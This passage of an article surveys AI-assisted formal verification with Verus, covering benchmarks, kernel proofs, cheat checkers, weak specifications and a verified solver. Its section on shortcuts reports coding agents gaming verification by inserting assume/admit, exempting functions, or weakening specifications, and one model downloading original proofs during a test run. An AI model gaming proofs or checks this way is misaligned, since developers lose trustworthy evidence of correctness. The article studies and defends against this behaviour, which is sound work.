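- At level 23, the function itself has also lost its proof annotations.
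- At level 24, the agent has only the code and its specification, and it has to invent whatever lemmas it needs.

The agent works in the full project instead of a prepared file, so it also has to find the relevant definitions. Silva and colleagues applied the method to six projects, five of which also appear in VeruSAGE-Bench, and obtained 10,095 levels for 819 targets (functions or theorems to prove). They tested agents on a sample of 60 targets. For each target, they used binary search to find the highest level the agent could solve, making up to three attempts at each level tested and taking the majority result.

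OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved the final level, with no lemmas supplied, for 52 of the 60 targets. Yet it reliably solved only 35% of the levels. The two figures are compatible because the second counts levels:

score = (sum of the highest reliable levels) / (sum of all levels)

A short proof adds a handful of levels to this sum, and a long one adds hundreds. Sol finished nine of the ten Anvil targets but scored only 11% on Anvil, because the tenth target has 894 of the 981 levels and Sol reached only level 23. That target is a theorem that four controllers sharing a cluster behave safely and eventually settle into a stable state, and its original proof uses 655 lemmas. It accounts for about a third of all the levels in the sample, and without it Sol's overall score would be about 50% instead of 35%. All eight targets that Sol failed to finish have at least 86 levels, so its overall score mainly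 reflects its difficulty with a few very large proofs.

The score also depends on the spending limit, which was $5 per attempt. Of Sol's 107 failed attempts, 88 ended because they reached that limit. By comparison, Sonnet 4.5 had cost an average of $12.31 per Anvil controller task in VeruSAGE-Bench, even with the lemma statements supplied. Sol would probably score higher with a larger budget, but Silva and colleagues did not measure by how much.

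GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, also scored 35%, at about a fifth of Sol's total cost. It never reached the $5 limit. In most of its failures, it stopped on its own, sometimes because it judged a task impossible that it solved in another attempt. Luna solved 16 of the 44 levels on which Sol had reached the limit. How agents rank under a fixed budget therefore depends on their prices as well as their skill.

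Inductive arguments were still difficult for these newer models. One of the long targets is a safety proof for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several machines consistent. Every level from 112 to 223 includes the same three inductive lemmas. Whenever Luna failed one of these levels, it had proved all the required lemmas except those three.

Five of the six projects had been public for some time, so memorisation could again explain the successes. Silva's team cut off internet access after Sol downloaded the original proofs in a preliminary run, but a model could still remember them from training. If it did, its rebuilt proofs should contain the same lemmas as the originals, but across 200 solved levels with missing lemmas, Sol's proofs restated only 11% of the deleted ones on average. In about half of these levels Sol wrote entirely different lemmas, and in about a third it needed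 none. The similarity was lowest at the levels that supplied the fewest lemmas, where a remembered proof would have helped most. The exception was Vest, a library for reading and writing binary data, where Sol restated 73% of the deleted lemmas. Vest's proofs are short, so the model may have remembered these lemmas or arrived at the obvious ones.

### Concurrent code

VeruSAGE-Bench left out functions that use Verus' permission types for unsafe code or its notation for concurrent protocols, because experts considered them too complex. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap with 75 tasks on multithreaded code.

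In 42 of the tasks, the missing proof surrounds an atomic operation, which reads or changes a shared value in one indivisible step. For example, when a thread takes a lock with an atomic operation, the ghost code has to give the thread the matching permission to use the protected memory. In the other 33 tasks, the agent has to prove that one kind of step in the abstract protocol, such as a reader releasing a lock, preserves the protocol's invariants.

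GPT-5.6 Luna, running in four coding agents with 20 minutes per task, filled between 75% and 85% of these single gaps. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the agents repaired between 29% and 47% of the 17 modules tested. The researchers suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one, but the number of gaps alone accounts for most of the drop. The modules average about four gaps each, and an agent that filled each gap with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, would complete roughly 40% of the modules.

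None of the agents could fill seven of the single gaps, all of which involved atomic operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried later in two of the agents, filled five of these gaps but repaired only one of the seven modules that remained unsolved.

None of these tests on real systems included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. These models would probably succeed more often, especially on the long proofs that GPT-6 Sol could not finish for $5.

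### New proofs in a working kernel

In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extend the verification of CortenMM, the memory-management part of the Asterinas operating system kernel. Their system, KVerus, proved 23 functions and lemmas that had no proof before, whereas benchmarks mostly test whether models can reconstruct proofs that people have already completed. The kernel's developers reviewed and accepted the 1,387 lines it wrote, which make up 21% of CortenMM's proof code.

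KVerus used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and a script that gathered information for the model. The script follows references from the target function up to three steps through the project and collects the definitions it finds. It also keeps a searchable list of lemmas. Many of CortenMM's lemmas have no comments, so the model first writes a short description of what each one proves. When Verus rejects a proof, the script looks up the part of the Verus documentation relevant to the error.

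KVerus reconstructed 52 of 166 existing CortenMM proofs in a test. The same model with only Verus' error messages reconstructed five, and KVerus without its lemma search reconstructed seven. These gains come from giving the model context that a coding agent could look up itself, but Liu and colleagues did not compare KVerus with such an agent.

The script's access to current documentation also helped because Verus changes often. Over six months, the developers had to adapt CortenMM's proofs to new versions of Verus eight times. After Verus began to require proof that loops end, AutoVerus solved 178 of 313 tasks on small programs, down from 234 under an older version. KVerus barely changed, going from 254 to 251.

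KVerus still needed help from experts. It proved that 10 of the 15 kinds of step in one CortenMM protocol preserve the protocol's invariants. The other five failed because of problems in the specification. One allowed a thread to skip past the end of the memory range it was locking, and an expert had to add the missing conditions. Some valid proofs also needed editing. KVerus wrote more than 100 lines for one proof, which showed that the protocol's invariants hold at the start, and an expert later proved the same thing in 34.

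## Whether the right thing was proved: shortcuts, specifications and whole programs (2026)

Failed proofs revealed the errors in CortenMM's protocol. But a successful proof can be worthless if the model took a shortcut or the specification required too little. Software can detect most shortcuts, but people who know what the program is for must still judge whether a specification requires the right thing.

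### Shortcuts and cheat checkers

In the VeruSAGE experiments, Yang and colleagues found that coding agents with no cheat checker sometimes took shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 14% of its tasks, Sonnet 4.5 in 7% and GPT-5 in 2%. The benchmark has 849 tasks, so 14% is about 120. Some agents used `assume` or `admit` to assume the fact they were supposed to prove. Others exempted a whole function from checking, or changed a precondition or postcondition to make the proof easier.

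When the prompt told the agents to run a cheat checker, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model. The remaining shortcuts tended to come from tasks the model could not solve, where it used an assumption in place of the missing part of the proof. People do the same in unfinished work, as Atmosphere's developers did, and a text search for `assume` finds these gaps. A changed postcondition is harder to notice because the file looks normal unless someone compares it with the original.

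The checker may also have led agents to more real proofs. GPT-5 proved 26% more tasks with the checker and a copy of Verus' standard library than without them, Sonnet 4 proved 24% more and Sonnet 4.5 proved 9% more. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 also gave up less quickly, and GPT-5 spent 53% more time per task. Yang's team removed the checker and the library together, so the checker's contribution cannot be separated from the library's in these figures.

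A cheat checker compares the finished file with the one the agent received. Like Lynette in AutoVerus, it rejects the file if the agent has changed the code or the specification, or exempted anything new from Verus's checking. The agent can add lemmas, assertions and invariants, as long as Verus proves them.

SeVerus could not score submissions without such a check. When Silva and colleagues remove a lemma's proof but keep its statement, they replace the proof with `assume(false)`. Verus accepts this, so on the easiest levels an agent could return the project unchanged and it would still verify. A level therefore counts as solved only if the submission also passes a separate check for shortcuts, altered code and weakened specifications. Such checks can also reject correct proofs, as the one in the scripted VeruSAGE system could.

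A cheat checker uses the original specification as its standard, so it cannot test whether that specification describes what users need. If a model also writes the specification, the checker has no original to compare it with.

### Specifications that are too weak

The function `largest` from the first section needs both of its postconditions. Without the requirement that the result occurs in the vector, this version passes:

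```rust
fn largest(v: &Vec<u64>) -> (result: u64)
    requires
        v.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() ==> v[k] <= result,
{
    u64::MAX
}
```

The function returns `u64::MAX`, the largest 64-bit number, without reading the vector. The proof needs no loop, invariant or lemma, and contains no shortcut for a cheat checker to find. Other changes to the specification have similar effects.

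| Change to the specification | Function that can then pass | Result for [3, 9, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "the result occurs in the vector" | Always return the largest 64-bit number | 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 |
| Drop "no element is larger" | Return the first element | 3 |
| Add the precondition that the vector has one element | Return the first element | None, because verified code may not pass this vector |
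| Add a precondition that is never true | Anything | None, because verified code may not call the function at all |

A model that writes both the program and its specification can end up with any of these by accident, since a weaker specification is easier to satisfy. AlphaVerus' filter would catch the problem in the first row, because it uses a model to look for a trivial program that meets the specification. Specifications that leave out one rare case are harder to catch this way. For example, if a sorting function's specification covers every list except those with repeated elements, no trivial program satisfies it, but a sorting function that drops duplicates still would.

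### Specifications that are false

A specification can also require something impossible. One file in Atmosphere contained 13 lemmas, ten of them without proofs. Sonnet 4.5 completed the file in 12 minutes for $11 and pointed out that five of the lemmas needed different statements. The human experts agreed on all five.

One of these lemmas stated that if you remove the first element of any non-empty sequence, the rest does not contain that element. After Verus rejected several proofs, the model found a counterexample to the lemma itself. Removing the first element of [1, 1] leaves [1], which still contains 1. The model confirmed in the standard library's definition that removal works this way, then added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates.

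The original lemma was dangerous as well as unprovable. A proof that relied on it before anyone had proved it could have applied it to [1, 1] and concluded that [1] both contains 1 and does not. Verus would then have accepted any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Verus is much better at exposing a false lemma than at exposing a weak specification. Attempts to prove a false lemma keep failing, and eventually someone asks why, but a weak specification makes the proof easier, so nothing fails. Even in the Atmosphere case, someone who knew the project had to decide that the added condition was a repair. This could not be left to software alone, because the condition makes the lemma weaker, and a cheat checker exists to reject such changes.

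### A verified solver

Benchmark tasks come with correct code and a finished specification for every function. Developers of a new system start with neither and often revise both as they go, for instance when a postcondition turns out to be too weak for the code that depends on it. In 2025, Yang and colleagues had no evidence that models could break down a system-wide goal into suitable specifications for the system's parts.

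In a November 2026 project, a newer model did more of that work. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (Hart, 2026) describes a solver for a class of optimisation problems that arise in areas such as quantum information theory. Hart wrote the Rust program by hand, then directed Claude Fable 5.1 to write the whole verification, almost 18,000 lines of Verus.

Claude was very good at the proofs. In one case, a "for all" statement could have sent Z3 into an endless series of substitutions, each producing the expression that triggers the next. Claude hid the definition containing the statement and gave the rest of the proof a single lemma about it, so Z3 never had to expand the definition. Sonnet 4.5 had failed many NRKernel tasks because the developers had hidden definitions in the same way.

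The specifications needed more supervision. Claude usually designed them well, but Hart's first prompts were ambiguous, and some specifications were weaker than intended. Hart reviewed the work in stages, sometimes with help from OpenAI's Codex, and had little trouble getting Claude to fix the weak specifications. It helped that Hart had written the code and knew what the proofs were supposed to establish.

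One part of the solver shows how much can depend on a single condition. It takes a symmetric matrix A and computes its eigenvalues, by finding matrices Q and B such that

A = Q B Qᵀ

where Q is orthogonal (its transpose is its inverse) and B is nearly diagonal. The diagonal of B then gives the approximate eigenvalues. If the specification did not require B to be nearly diagonal, a function could return B = A and the identity matrix for Q. Both remaining conditions would hold for every input, although the function had computed nothing.

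Hart's specification therefore limits the entries off the diagonal. An n × n matrix has n(n − 1) of them, and the code stops when each is smaller than a threshold t. The sum of their squares is then less than n(n − 1)t², so their combined size is less than

√(n(n − 1)) · t

For a 3 × 3 matrix and a threshold of 10⁻⁸, this is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. A standard matrix theorem turns this into a limit on the total error in the eigenvalues.

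### What the solver's proofs guarantee

The solver looks for a matrix X that minimizes an objective function subject to linear equations. X must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and xᵀXx is nonnegative for every vector x. The solver also computes a solution to a companion problem, the dual. If both solutions satisfy their constraints exactly and have the same objective value, a theorem guarantees that both are optimal.

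A numerical program can only come close to this, so the solver stops when the remaining discrepancies are below a set tolerance. Hart's main result is that those discrepancies really are small whenever the solver reports success. Users can also state a problem with several unknown matrices, which the solver combines into one large matrix. The proofs show that this conversion preserves the objective and that the final answer can violate the user's original constraints only by a limited amount.

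The proofs leave out three things that matter to a user:

- **Rounding.** Hart's proofs treat floating-point arithmetic as exact, partly because Verus offers little support for reasoning about it. In real 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 9,007,199,254,740,992 gives the same number back. In the proofs, the sum is larger by 1.
- **Convergence.** Nothing in Verus establishes that the solver ever reaches its tolerance. A published mathematical proof covers the underlying method, under conditions that users generally have to check by hand.
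- **Crashes.** The proofs describe what the solver returns when it returns normally. Hart did not analyse whether it can stop with a run-time error instead.

Even a solver that always gave up would satisfy the main guarantee, because it would never report success. This is acceptable for Hart's purpose, which was to determine whether a user should trust the answers the solver does give. Someone who needed an answer every time would require a stronger guarantee.

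### A Python interpreter and compiled libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a different approach, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. These properties are narrower than most Verus specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 MB but do not cover whether a library computes the right result.

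The Russian technology news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the same project also produced a whole program with a Verus proof, an interpreter written in Rust for a subset of Python. The proof shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves.

That description is itself a large specification, and any mistake in it would carry over into the verified interpreter. Testing against CPython can find such mistakes. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The remaining programs, roughly 850, behaved differently because of known edge cases. These mismatches do not contradict the proof, which concerns the written description of Python and not CPython itself.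 Most new software has no older version to compare it with, so its developers cannot check a specification this way.

### Reviewing intent instead of code

For a verified bitset, which stores a set of small numbers as individual bits, Crichton wrote the specifications largely by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs. This division suits a small library. The goal was easy to state because a bitset should behave like an ordinary mathematical set.

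Even so, Crichton's specification needed a rule that has no counterpart in ordinary sets: unused bits must be zero. A bitset for the numbers 0 to 99 uses two 64-bit integers, which leaves 28 bits unused. If any of these were set to one, a function that tests whether one set is contained in another by comparing whole integers could give the wrong answer.

Business software rarely has such a simple mathematical model, and the people who know what it should do often cannot read Verus. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, built the prototype *PDD Kit* (2026) with Microsoft Research for teams in this position. Its developers warn against "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own specification and then proves something that rules out almost nothing. They consider a successful check against the wrong specification worse than no check, because it looks like assurance.

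With PDD Kit, people do most of their reviewing before the code exists:

1. The team describes in plain language what the software should do. The tool reads the existing code and asks the questions a careful reviewer would ask.
2. It records the answers in a document, which two reviewers have to approve.
3. It turns the parts that can be made precise into Verus postconditions. Tests cover the rest, such as user interfaces and third-party cryptography.
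4. A coding agent writes the program, and Verus checks it against the postconditions. A language model also looks for gaps. If the specification contradicts itself, the question goes back to the team.

One of GitHub Next's examples is the rule "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." A program that never issues an admin token obeys this rule, so the team also has to specify that administrators who ask for a token receive one. The tool's questions are useful only if they bring out omissions like this. The tool can also drop conditions when it translates the approved document into Verus, as language models did when translating specifications for the vericoding benchmark. GitHub Next has not published how often either problem occurs or how much reviewing time the method saves.

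Amazon uses Verus to prove critical Rust code correct, according to *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026), written by one of the tool's creators. This code includes key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon's use of Verus is evidence of demand for such proofs, but it does not show that AI can write them.

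An Amazon engineer's personal project gives a better idea of how far some programmers now trust agents. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) describes a library that lets programs on different machines take turns using a shared resource. A coding agent worked on it for a day. Brooker spent about three hours on it and didn't read a line of the implementation. He expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else he has written in 30 years as a professional.

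Brooker did pay close attention to how other programmers would use the library. A program holds the resource for a limited time. If it checks that it still has access but then pauses too long, another program may take over before it acts. This can happen even if the library has no bugs. Brooker therefore designed the interface to make the time limit obvious, and added a way to write data without relying on clocks.
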